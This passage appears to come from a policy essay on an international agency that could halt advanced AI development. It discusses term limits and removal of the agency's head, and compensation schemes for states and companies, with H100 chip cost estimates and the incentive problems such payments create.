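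A safer design might give the agency head one longer term with no renewal, keep that person in office until a successor arrives, and let an outside official choose the successor if members miss a deadline. The WTO's director-general can already choose panelists this way. But a major power could be stuck for years with a head it distrusted, and it might respond by withholding data or leaving. Letting two thirds of the members dismiss the head would help a little, though probably not enough to satisfy a government used to having a veto.

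Members could agree in advance to compensate states and companies for what a halt costs them. This would make leaving the agreement less attractive, and a fixed formula would leave less to negotiate when members voted. Scher and colleagues note that the US government may have to pay owners if it seizes their chips, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. They also estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion, before counting buildings, electricity or lost profits.

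Nobody has worked out who would pay compensation between countries, or whether rich governments would agree to fund it. A company might also announce a huge training run it never meant to start, in order to claim for the loss. A state that received generous payments during a halt would have a reason to vote to continue it. To prevent this, payments would have to shrink over time, or stop for any state that voted against resuming after a technical review had found no problems. But stopping payments in that case would penalise a government that sincerely thought the review was wrong.
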